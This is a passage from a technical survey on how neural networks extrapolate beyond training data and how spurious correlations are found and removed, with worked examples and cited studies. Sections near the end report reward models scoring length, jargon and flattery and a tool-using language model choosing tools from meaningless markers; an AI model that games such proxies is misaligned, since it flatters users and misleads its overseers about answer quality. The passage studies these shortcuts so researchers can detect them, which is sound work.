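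The process also gives an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data but only up to the standard deviation of the prior. If that is 3, the prediction at $x=4$ is roughly $0\pm3$, and the true value is more than five standard deviations away. According to *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), which calls the return to the prior mean "mean-reversion", robust extrapolation requires a non-zero mean function or a kernel with long-range correlations, either of which expresses a belief about the function.

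### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $u$ of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function to it, often the ReLU, $\max(0,u)$. With one input variable, the output of any ReLU network changes slope only where a unit switches on or off, so it is a straight line beyond the last switch. How far out the last switch lies depends on the network.

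Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answered that question for networks trained by gradient descent. Their theorem covers networks with two layers and squared loss in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. Take any direction $v$ from the origin and move a distance $t$ along it. For any further step $h>0$,

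$$\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}\ \to\ \beta_v\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and may differ between directions. The left side comes within $\varepsilon$ of $\beta_v$ once $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and found that straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. The theorem describes inputs far from the origin. Kim (2025) finds in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* that extrapolation to points close to the origin is quadratic.

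A ReLU network that extrapolates along straight lines can still get a linear target wrong. It can represent both $y=x$ and $y=|x|$, and data with only positive $x$ cannot distinguish them. Xu and colleagues prove that a network in the same idealised setting learns a linear target everywhere, given enough examples, if the training support includes a connected region that reaches every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or one input never varied. Linear regression needs only $d$ linearly independent examples for $d$ variables, whereas the network needs more varied data because it is more flexible. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why spurious correlations harm extrapolation. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, some combinations of features are missing from the data.

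*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to targets made of straight pieces. A ReLU network can extrapolate $|x|$ almost perfectly if the training data covers the corner. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

### Other activation functions and normalisation

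Tanh and sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs. Dakhmouche and Gorji (*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, 2025) prove that a one-input network of such units approaches a constant exponentially fast beyond the training interval. That constant need not be close to the value at the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The function equals 9 at both edges, but the network's predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

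The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is standard in transformers (the networks behind language models), shows why it is risky to infer a network's default from a single unit. A GELU unit computes $u\,\Phi(u)$, with $\Phi$ the normal distribution function from the previous section. It grows linearly for large positive $u$ and goes to zero for large negative $u$, so one might expect a network of such units to diverge on one side only. But adding two units with opposite input weights gives

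$$x\,\Phi(x)+(-x)\,\Phi(-x)=x\,(2\Phi(x)-1)\approx|x|\quad\text{for large }|x|$$

which grows on both sides. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ on the same interval with 64 GELU units, of which 34 ended up with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Far from the data the slopes were +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At $x=200$ the network predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks of different sizes, 14 diverged on both sides, and the other had only positive input weights. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

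Many networks also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activities and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the activities by ten makes no difference to later layers. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that in infinitely wide networks, one such layer keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Ziomek and colleagues also trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation had an $R^2$ of 0.50, a network without it had 0.31, and boosted trees had 0.27. On held-out small proteins, all of them scored between 0.58 and 0.61. The bound prevents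 absurd predictions, but Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that it is a disadvantage if the true trend continues outside the training data.

### Similar test errors, different extrapolations

*Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning* (Yüksel, Bahtiyar and Soydaner, 2026) compares several of these defaults in four models trained to predict the masses of hadrons, the particles made of quarks. The data were 432 conventional hadrons, none with more than one charm quark or more than one bottom quark. The researchers then tested the models on 30 measured particles outside this set, including exotic particles with four or five quarks and three particles with two charm quarks. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in MeV; a proton's mass is 938 MeV.

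| Model | Held-out conventional hadrons | 30 new particles | Three with two charm quarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (tanh) | 198 | 294 | 168 |
| Gaussian process | 169 | 781 | 443 |
| Boosted trees (two versions) | 175 and 176 | 844 and 878 | about 1,180 |

The network had the highest error on the held-out set but by far the lowest on the new particles. Since no training example had two charm quarks, the trees contained no threshold between one and two, so adding a second charm quark did not change their predictions. The Gaussian process's predictions moved part of the way back to its prior mean, about 2,000 MeV. For particles with two bottom quarks, which nobody has yet observed, it predicted an average mass of 4,300 MeV, while theory predicts about 10,000 MeV.

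The network had learned roughly how much mass each heavy quark adds and continued the trend. Its tanh units must level off eventually, which may help explain why it predicted masses of 9,300 to 9,400 MeV for particles with two bottom quarks, below the theoretical values. Its advantage over the trees also depended on the kind of extrapolation, and the trees did about as well on ten excited particles whose quark contents did occur in training.

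### Drifting to the best constant guess

Networks for images and text have far more inputs than these, and they often have another default. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach a constant, namely the best guess for a model that has to ignore its input:

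$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(c,y_i)$$

For squared error, $c^*$ is the average training target, which would be $4/3$ in the example of $x^2$ on $[0,2]$ with evenly spread inputs. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, $c^*$ is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers across eight datasets and three loss functions. The shifts included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews from a different source. To measure each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, and recorded the average probability it gave to the correct answer for the new ones. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 meant that it did so perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions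 moved closer to $c^*$. Some of the networks also predicted a variance, which grew with the shift in examples with rotated digits and noisy photographs. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

Each layer of a network computes $W\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ are the features from the previous layer, $W$ the weights and $b$ a constant called the bias. In the proposed mechanism, training aligns the weights with the few directions in which the training features vary. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller, and the loss of signal accumulates from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, the output was close to $c^*$. They also proved, for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, that the output becomes small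 unless the features keep a component along one particular direction in each layer. Networks do not always revert. The exceptions include adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when, or how far, a network will revert.

### How the findings fit together, and what they mean for decisions

Outside their data, networks continue a slope forever under some conditions and fall back to a constant under others. Rocha and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities cannot diverge, because they lie between 0 and 1, and that normalisation layers also limit the output. A regression network with few inputs and no normalisation has no such limits.

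The shifts also differ, since Xu and colleagues moved the input further and further along a line, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images or text. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, doubling every input doubles the output, so a change of scale alone cannot make the network revert to a default prediction, but inputs with unfamiliar content can still produce weak features. The number of dimensions may also matter. Ziomek and colleagues note that random high-dimensional inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes the training sets in their proof of unlimited growth very unlikely.

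Reversion to a constant can be useful if the constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one earns an average of

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$$

A network trained to predict the reward of each action should therefore drift to −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the program abstains. A standard classifier drifts to the class frequencies instead, and a program that always picks its most probable class never abstains. On four datasets, both approaches earned similar rewards on familiar inputs, but the reward-predicting network increasingly outperformed the standard classifier as the shift grew. A standard classifier can also abstain if it is set to answer only when the top probability exceeds 80%, above which a guess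 has a positive expected reward. That rule depends on the probabilities staying accurate under the shift.

In other settings, predicting a constant is dangerous. A storm model whose predictions drift back towards familiar intensities would underestimate the storms people most need to be warned about. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure in some respects worse than divergence, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

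A modeller can look for a fitted model's default without any new targets. One way is to move one input well beyond its training range while holding the others fixed, and plot the predictions. This also works for pretrained models for tabular data, whose default is hard to derive from their design. For images, the modeller can add more and more noise instead. The plot shows what the model will do, and the modeller then has to judge whether the real quantity would behave the same way.

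### When smoothness allows real extrapolation

*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) makes the mild assumption that the true function's slope never exceeds a number $L$. It shows that some ReLU network then has an error outside the training region of at most about $L$ times the distance from that region, plus its error inside the region. If the training region for $x^2$ ends at $x=2$, then at $x=4$ the distance is 2 and $L$ is 8, so the first term alone allows an error of 16. More data can reduce only the error inside the region.

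To make the error outside shrink as well, Adcock and colleagues assume that the function is holomorphic, meaning that it has a convergent Taylor series around every point, including points with complex coordinates, in some region around the data. With one input between −1 and 1, two numbers decide how far extrapolation can go. The number $\rho$ measures how far the function extends into the complex plane before it breaks down. The other depends on the distance $\omega$ to which one wants to predict:

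$$\zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}$$

If $\zeta(\omega)<\rho$, there are polynomials of degree $n$ whose error out to $\omega$ shrinks roughly like $(\zeta(\omega)/\rho)^n$. For example, $1/(x+3)$ is undefined at $x=-3$, so $\rho=\zeta(3)\approx5.83$. For predictions out to $\omega=2$, $\zeta(2)\approx3.73$, so each extra degree multiplies the error by about 0.64.

Noise makes extrapolation difficult. Some polynomials of degree 10 stay between −1 and 1 on the training interval but reach 262,087 at $x=2$, so an error of one millionth in the fit can become an error of 0.26 in the prediction. A lower degree limits this amplification, but Adcock and colleagues explain that it also makes the error fall only as a power of the available budget rather than exponentially.

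With many inputs the cost can be smaller, because learning is already that slow inside the training region. Suppose that the training inputs fill a cube from −1 to 1 in every variable, and that the function becomes smoother from each variable to the next. Let $r$ measure its overall smoothness. For a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the error with $m$ noise-free examples falls roughly like $m^{1-1/p}$, apart from logarithmic factors, both inside the cube and throughout a larger one from $-\omega$ to $\omega$, provided that the variables' roughness declines fast enough for that $p$ and

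$$\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1}<1+r$$

When $r=10$ and $p=0.5$, the guaranteed error falls like $1/m$, but the larger cube can extend only to about 1.34. Raising $p$ to 0.9 lets the cube extend to about 3.6, but the guaranteed error then falls only like $m^{-0.11}$. Predicting further out therefore requires a smoother function or far more data.

Ordinary tanh networks showed a similar slowdown in experiments, even though they didn't use the information about the larger cube that the theorems require. For a model of an electrical circuit with six inputs, the error with $m$ training examples fell like $m^{-0.40}$ inside the training cube and like $m^{-0.19}$ over a cube 30% wider. Halving the error therefore took about 6 times as many examples inside the training cube and 38 times as many over the wider one. For a model of a piston with seven inputs, the error fell like $m^{-0.44}$ inside the training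 cube and like $m^{-0.21}$ over a cube 40% wider.

Adcock and colleagues call holomorphy a strong assumption, though many models in physics and engineering satisfy it. The assumption rules out any function with a sudden change of regime. A holomorphic function of one variable that is zero on an interval is zero wherever it extends. This excludes the flood model from the previous section in which damage begins only when the water rises above the dike.

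## Finding the spurious correlations a model relies on

Default behaviour matters most for inputs far from the training data. On more ordinary inputs, the main danger is that the model relies on a spurious cue, such as the grass behind the cows. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source won't reveal this, because the cue predicts the label there too.

### Where spurious correlations come from

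Some spurious correlations arise because a feature and the label share a common cause. Ye and colleagues mention networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals. The hospital determines which token appears in the image. If some hospitals treat more pneumonia than others, the token helps predict the disease at those hospitals but may not help at a new one.

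Selecting data can create a correlation between two things that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose half of the photographs sent to an archive show a rare animal, half show a beach, and the two are independent. The archivist keeps every photograph that shows at least one of them. In the archive, half of the photographs with a beach show a rare animal, and all of those without a beach do. A classifier trained on the archive would treat a beach as evidence that a photograph does not show a rare animal, although this correlation does not hold outside the archive.

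A cue can also be an effect of the target. A doctor who finds a collapsed lung may insert a chest drain, which shows up in later X-rays. A classifier that detects drains scores well on those X-rays but misses undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

With few examples and many features, some spurious correlations can arise by chance. A yes-or-no feature decided by coin tosses has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the labels of 20 photographs, so among a million such features, about one will match all 20. More examples from the same source remove these chance correlations but not the other kinds, which are part of the training distribution.

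Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built the three systematic kinds of spurious correlation into collections of book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. To imitate an effect of the label, they inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another and never in the test set. For a common cause, they used a hidden coin toss that influenced both the label and the inserted words. For selection, they left the text unchanged and dropped examples until an existing feature agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of the rest. In all nine combinations of mechanism and collection, ERM did worse on the reversed test set, by 7 to 58 percentage points, than a method that compares environments, which the next section explains.

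Knowing where a correlation comes from helps predict which shift will break it: a new hospital, a different archivist, or patients at an earlier stage of the disease. It also affects which remedy to choose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) states that a method designed for one causal structure may not work for another.

### Correct inference from the wrong distribution

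Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common, using two yes-or-no cues. The animal's outline agrees with the label 80% of the time, both in training and in use. The background agrees with it 95% of the time in training but only 10% in use. Given the label, the two cues are independent. Let $a$ stand for the outline and $b$ for the background, each scored $+1$ if it points to a cow and $-1$ if it points to a camel. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a cow under the training distribution are

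$$a\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}+b\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx1.39\,a+2.94\,b$$

Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sum always has the same sign as $b$. The best classifier for the training distribution therefore predicts from the background alone, and is right 95% of the time in training but 10% of the time in use. A classifier that used only the outline would be right 80% of the time in both.

| Outline points to | Background points to | Probability of a cow in training | Probability of a cow in use |
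|---|---|---|---|
| cow | cow | 98.7% | 30.8% |
| camel | cow | 82.6% | 2.7% |

The classifier's confidence does not show that it is likely to be wrong. When both cues indicate a cow, it predicts a cow with 98.7% probability but is right less than a third of the time.

No other rule based on these two cues scores higher on the training distribution, and more examples would only make the estimate of the background's log-odds, 2.94, more precise. The problem is that the distribution is different in use, where the correct log-odds for the background would be $\ln(0.1/0.9)=-2.20$. The best rule there predicts the opposite of the class that the background indicated in training, and it scores 90%, but nobody could learn that rule from the training data.

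Adding a second, independent cue as good as the outline would not outweigh the background, since $2\times1.39=2.77$ is still less than 2.94. But if the background had agreed with the label only 75% of the time in training, its log-odds would have been 1.10, less than the outline's 1.39, and the model would have followed the outline in every case.

### Why models use a cue they don't need

In that example, the background adds information because the outline is an imperfect predictor. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this part of its definition of a spurious feature, which must carry information about the target in training that the core features lack, and carry none in deployment. If the core features determine the target completely, no other feature can add information, so no feature is spurious by this definition. Yet networks rely on backgrounds even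 when the animal's shape fully determines the label.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models rely on spurious correlations even in tasks that should be easy. It studies linear classifiers, which predict from the sign of a weighted sum. If some linear rule fits all the training examples, gradient descent on the usual classification losses slowly approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

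Let the shape score be $+1$ for every cow and $-1$ for every camel, and let the background be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. If the training set contains at least one example of each combination, the weights must satisfy $w_1+w_2\ge1$ and $w_1-w_2\ge1$. The smallest solution is $(1,0)$, which ignores the background no matter how rare cows on sand are. So this simple version of the problem doesn't reproduce the reliance on background seen in practice.

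Real data differ in that separating more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this for handwritten digits and small photographs, and suspect that larger samples simply contain more of the rare, hard cases. Suppose that the many animals on their usual background include some with a shape score of only 0.5 on the correct side, while the few on an unusual background all score 2. The conditions become

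$$0.5w_1+w_2\ge1\ \text{ (usual background)},\qquad 2w_1-w_2\ge1\ \text{ (unusual background)}$$

Using shape alone requires the weights $(2,0)$, whose squares sum to 4. The weights $(0.8,\,0.6)$ also satisfy both conditions, and their squares sum to 1, the minimum. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background to classify the large group with smaller weights. It then misclassifies a hard case on an unusual background, with a score of $0.5\times0.8-0.6=-0.2$, though shape alone would have classified that case correctly.

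Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate the small group by shape alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. They prove that the background's weight lies between $1-2\sqrt r$ and $1/r-1$. If $r=0.01$, the weight is at least 0.8, and if $r=0.9$, it is at most about 0.11. The geometry can lower accuracy even without a visible correlation. In one experiment, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. When every test picture was greenish, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

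Stopping gradient descent after a finite time causes another problem, which they call a statistical skew. It arises even with the four simple combinations above. Suppose the background agrees with the label in a share $p=0.95$ of the training examples. At the start, every example pulls equally on the weights, so the first step moves the weights for shape and background in the proportion 1 to $p-(1-p)=0.9$. For the exponential loss $e^{-y(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}$ and infinitely small steps, the weights at time $t$ are

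$$w_1=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big],\qquad w_2=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

The background's weight soon levels off at about 1.47, half the log-odds of 2.94 from the two-cue example. The shape's weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically, because well-classified examples barely change the weights. The background's weight is 24% of the shape's at $t=1{,}000$ and still 11% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. At $t=1{,}000$ the classifier gets all four combinations right, but it would fail if the background signal became about five times as strong.

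To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue. They also show that for linear models, on tasks that meet five simplifying conditions, the cue does no harm if neither skew is present. They expect models to fail in additional ways on real tasks.

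### Cues that a network learns first

The neural tangent kernel from the previous section measures how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for another. It splits a network's output into components, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. With squared loss and learning rate $\eta$, the share of error left in a component after time $t$ is $e^{-\eta\lambda_it}$, so the network learns components with large eigenvalues first. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show that a cue gets a large eigenvalue just by being present in most of the training data.

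They prove this for linear networks and data in Gaussian clusters. Suppose 95% of the photographs show an animal on its usual background and lie around $+1$ (cows) or $-1$ (camels) on one axis. The other 5% lie around $+1$ or $-1$ on a second axis, perpendicular to the first. Within each cluster, the variance in every direction is 0.1. Their formulas then give

$$\lambda=0.1+\pi,\qquad w=\frac{\pi}{0.1+\pi}$$

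where $\pi$ is the share of photographs on an axis and $w$ is the weight of that axis in the fully trained network. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. By the time the network has removed 99% of the error in the common component, 52% of the error in the rare one remains.

Longer training does not make the weights equal; they end at 0.90 and 0.33. The network then misclassifies about 0.15% of new photographs with the usual background and 14% of those with an unusual one. Equal weights would have made both rates 1.3%. But here too, the bias towards the common group lowers the average error on the training distribution, to 0.8%. If the variance within the clusters were close to zero, both weights would be close to 1.

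Lim and colleagues find that the preference can persist when training penalises large margins, so margins don't fully explain it. In their experiments with small convolutional networks, the components with large eigenvalues focused on the background in a task with waterbirds and landbirds, and on the edges of the face or the background in a task about hair colour. These experiments support the theory, but its formulas cover only the linear case.

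### Agents and reward models

Language models that use tools can learn to base an intermediate decision, such as which tool to use, on an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for correct final answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and suited to a web search, and half were mathematical and suited to running Python code. The researchers added a meaningless marker to every factual question, then tested the model on mathematical questions with and without the marker.

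One marker was a line naming a web index as the question's source. On grade-school word problems, it raised the share of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the marker and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would barely have revealed the effect. The suitable tool was obvious from the questions, so this is another case of a model using an unnecessary cue.

For another marker, an instruction about the format of the answer, Yang and colleagues varied how reliably it went with factual questions:

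| Marked training questions suited to search | Extra searches on hard mathematics (percentage points) | Extra searches on word problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect appears somewhere between 70% and 80%. The threshold may well differ for other markers and models, since each row comes from a single training run.

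When markers that suggested programming were added to the mathematical questions, the model did not develop a similar habit of running code. The model had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. When they put the programming markers on factual questions instead, the extra searches came to at most 3.5 points, so the marker's meaning also matters. Penalizing tool calls that a second model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches.

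Reward models can also rely on spurious correlations. A reward model learns to score a language model's answers from pairs in which a person preferred one answer to the other, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. If people's preferred answers are often longer or more flattering, the reward model may learn to score length or flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five such features, including length, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of $+0.36$ with the preferences of trained models and $-0.12$ with human preferences.

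*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the results of twelve existing reward models on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style and content of answers. The models picked the better answer in 80% to 91% of the easy pairs, but in only 34.5% to 53% of the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Nine of the twelve scored below 50% on the hard pairs. A model that only failed to recognise quality would score about 50%, so these nine were favouring the elaborate style. Ye and colleagues also trained a model to disregard several cues at once. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, but it still got only 46.9% of the hard pairs right, so a near-zero average correlation is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a cue.

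### Listing candidate cues

Detection starts with a list of possible cues. Anyone who knows how the data came about can draw one up by going through the sources above and asking what else the hospital determined, who selected the examples and what people did once they knew the answer. Software can extend the list. *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose surface patterns in texts and write each as a small program that returns true or false. Its main test case is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 were valid and distinct. The researchers kept ten that were clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. One was a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which tends to occur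 with contradiction.

A list can contain only cues that a person or program can express. For instance, the patterns in *UNMASK* exclude topic and style. In online comments labelled as toxic or not, *UNMASK* recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female".

Another way to find candidates is to start from the trained model. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) silenced short stretches of a recording to find which ones most affected a classifier's output, then used other models to generate text descriptions of them. One classifier had learned to detect applause from applause clips that all contained laughter, and the most widely agreed description was "laughter". The descriptions identified three of four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind in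 bird recordings, the method produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to check by listening.

### Comparing errors where cue and label disagree

If a classifier uses negation as a sign of contradiction, it should make more false reports of contradiction when negation is present. *UNMASK* therefore takes pairs that contain the cue but do not have the associated label, and compares the rate of such errors with the rate when the cue is absent. With error rates $r_1$ and $r_0$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_0$ examples, and $r$ the rate in both groups together, the usual two-proportion test computes

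$$z=\frac{r_1-r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_0}\right)}}$$

Suppose that 400 pairs contain a negation but no contradiction, and the classifier labels 60 of them (15%) as contradictions. Among 1,600 pairs with no negation and no contradiction, it labels 96 (6%) as contradictions. The combined rate is 7.8%, which gives the difference between the two rates a standard error of 0.015, so $z=0.09/0.015=6.0$. If negation made no difference, a value above 2.33 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

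The test doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the cue itself or to something that accompanies it. Sentences with negations, for example, may be harder for other reasons. All ten cues passed the test for both networks that *UNMASK* examined, BERT and RoBERTa, but further checks confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The test also needs examples in which cue and label disagree. If they always agree in the available data, as the red pixel and the label did in every training photograph, someone has to collect or create the missing examples.

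### Changing the cue alone

A more direct check is to alter the cue, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes. In *UNMASK*, one language model rewrote each example without the cue and another checked that the correct label had stayed the same. Removing negation words lowered the probability that BERT and RoBERTa assigned to contradiction, by about 8 percentage points on average for BERT. Removing three rarer patterns associated with contradiction changed BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. Two models trained on the same data can thus rely on different cues, a difference that analyzing the data alone would not reveal.

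BERT's predictions on film reviews, by contrast, hardly changed when a rewrite expressed the same opinion without words such as "superb" and "terrible", even though these words are strongly associated with the label. None of the 13 word patterns that *UNMASK* could test on two review collections counted as a shortcut.

Edits are rarely perfect. A person who checked 100 accepted rewrites found that 94 had kept the correct label. Removing one cue often removes others that occur with it, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any single cue. A small sample can also hide an effect. The cue with the strongest association in the MNLI data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the check on both networks, but its average effect was about 7 points, close to that of negation words, and the test had only 27 usable pairs. *UNMASK* counts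 the cue as unused, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the networks use it.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether a single added sentence could change a reward model's preferences. It took questions on which the model already preferred the correct answer and added a suggested answer to the user's message. All five reward models tested shifted significantly towards the suggestion, but the four newer ones shifted much less than the older one.

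When editing is impractical, researchers often compare different examples with and without the cue. This requires a control, because the examples without the cue may also be harder to classify. Bolaños and colleagues trained a classifier on bird recordings with wind, and its recall (averaged over birds and all other sounds) was 0.18 lower on recordings without wind. But a classifier trained without wind also did worse on those recordings, by 0.08, so part of the drop was due to their being harder. For recordings of liquids with women's speech, the control classifier did equally well with and without the cue, so the whole drop of 0.27 plausibly comes from the cue.

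### Looking at the worst group

The remaining check is to divide the examples into groups by label and cue, and to report the lowest accuracy of any group as well as the average. In the two-cue example, the classifier's training accuracy is 95%, but it is zero for animals whose background doesn't match the label. The real comment classifier in *UNMASK* had an average accuracy of 92.6%, but when the comments were divided into 16 groups by toxicity and the identity mentioned, its accuracy in the worst group was 59%.

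Worst-group accuracy covers only the listed groups, so a cue that nobody considered can still cause errors within a group whose overall accuracy is high. Small groups also make the figure unreliable. If a classifier were 90% accurate in each of 16 groups and the test set had 25 examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 80% by chance alone. Testing more examples per group, or retesting the lowest-scoring group on new examples, would show whether the gap is real.

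Anyone who then suppresses a cue should repeat the tests for the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, suppressing one can make it rely more on another, such as flattery or expressed confidence instead of length. It also cites evidence that some corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on questions for which people wanted a longer answer. Length is a spurious cue for some questions but a legitimate one for others, so a correction applied equally to every question can also suppress it where it is legitimate.

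## Using several environments and causal knowledge to choose features

The tests in the previous section work only for cues that somebody has listed. Data from several environments can also reveal unlisted spurious cues, because a spurious cue's relation to the label often changes between environments.

In the example of cows and camels, the outline agreed with the label in 80% of the training photographs and the background in 95%. Suppose those photographs came from country A. In photographs from country B, the outline again agrees 80% of the time, but the background agrees only 85% of the time. When the model is used, the background will agree 10% of the time.

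| What the classifier sees | Probability of a cow, country A | Country B | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a cow | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Background typical of cows (outline ignored) | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| Both point to a cow | 98.7% | 95.8% | 30.8% |
| Outline of a cow, background typical of camels | 17.4% | 41.4% | 97.3% |

Only the outline alone gives the same probability everywhere. A modeller can see this without any data from the place of use, because with 500 photographs from each country, the gap between the background's 95% and 85% agreement with the label is more than five standard errors. ERM does not use this difference. If the modeller merges equal numbers of photographs from the two countries, the background agrees with the label in 90% of them. The log-odds are then 2.20 for the background and 1.39 for the outline, so the best classifier for the merged data still always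 follows the background.

### Why stability is a clue to cause

A cause produces its effect through some mechanism, and the mechanism usually keeps working when other parts of the system change. More precisely, the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that does not act on the target itself (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015, *Causal inference using invariant prediction*). Relations that run through an effect of the target, or through a common cause, may change under such interventions.

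Data from several environments can settle questions that data from one leave open, such as whether fertiliser raises yield or good yields lead farmers to buy fertiliser. In the earlier example, both variables had variance 1 and their correlation was 0.8. Suppose that in a second region a patchy subsidy adds random variation to fertiliser use and raises its variance to 2. If fertiliser raises yield, a regression of yield on fertiliser has a slope of 0.8 in both regions. If yield drives fertiliser use, the covariance in the second region is still 0.8 but the slope falls to $0.8/2=0.4$. The subsidy serves as an experiment, provided that it does not affect yield in some other way.

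However, stability only suggests that a relationship is causal. The link between night-time brightness and the tides is stable but not causal, and comparing environments can reveal only the changes that occurred between them.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turn the clue into a statistical procedure. For every subset $S$ of the input variables, they test whether a single equation $Y=\mu+X_S\beta+\varepsilon$ holds in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of noise. The method returns the variables that all the surviving subsets share:

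$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\ \text{not rejected}}S,\qquad P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $S^*$ is the set of direct causes and $\alpha$ is the level of the test. The guarantee holds because the test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. When the test doesn't reject $S^*$, $S^*$ is one of the subsets being intersected, so the intersection contains only direct causes.

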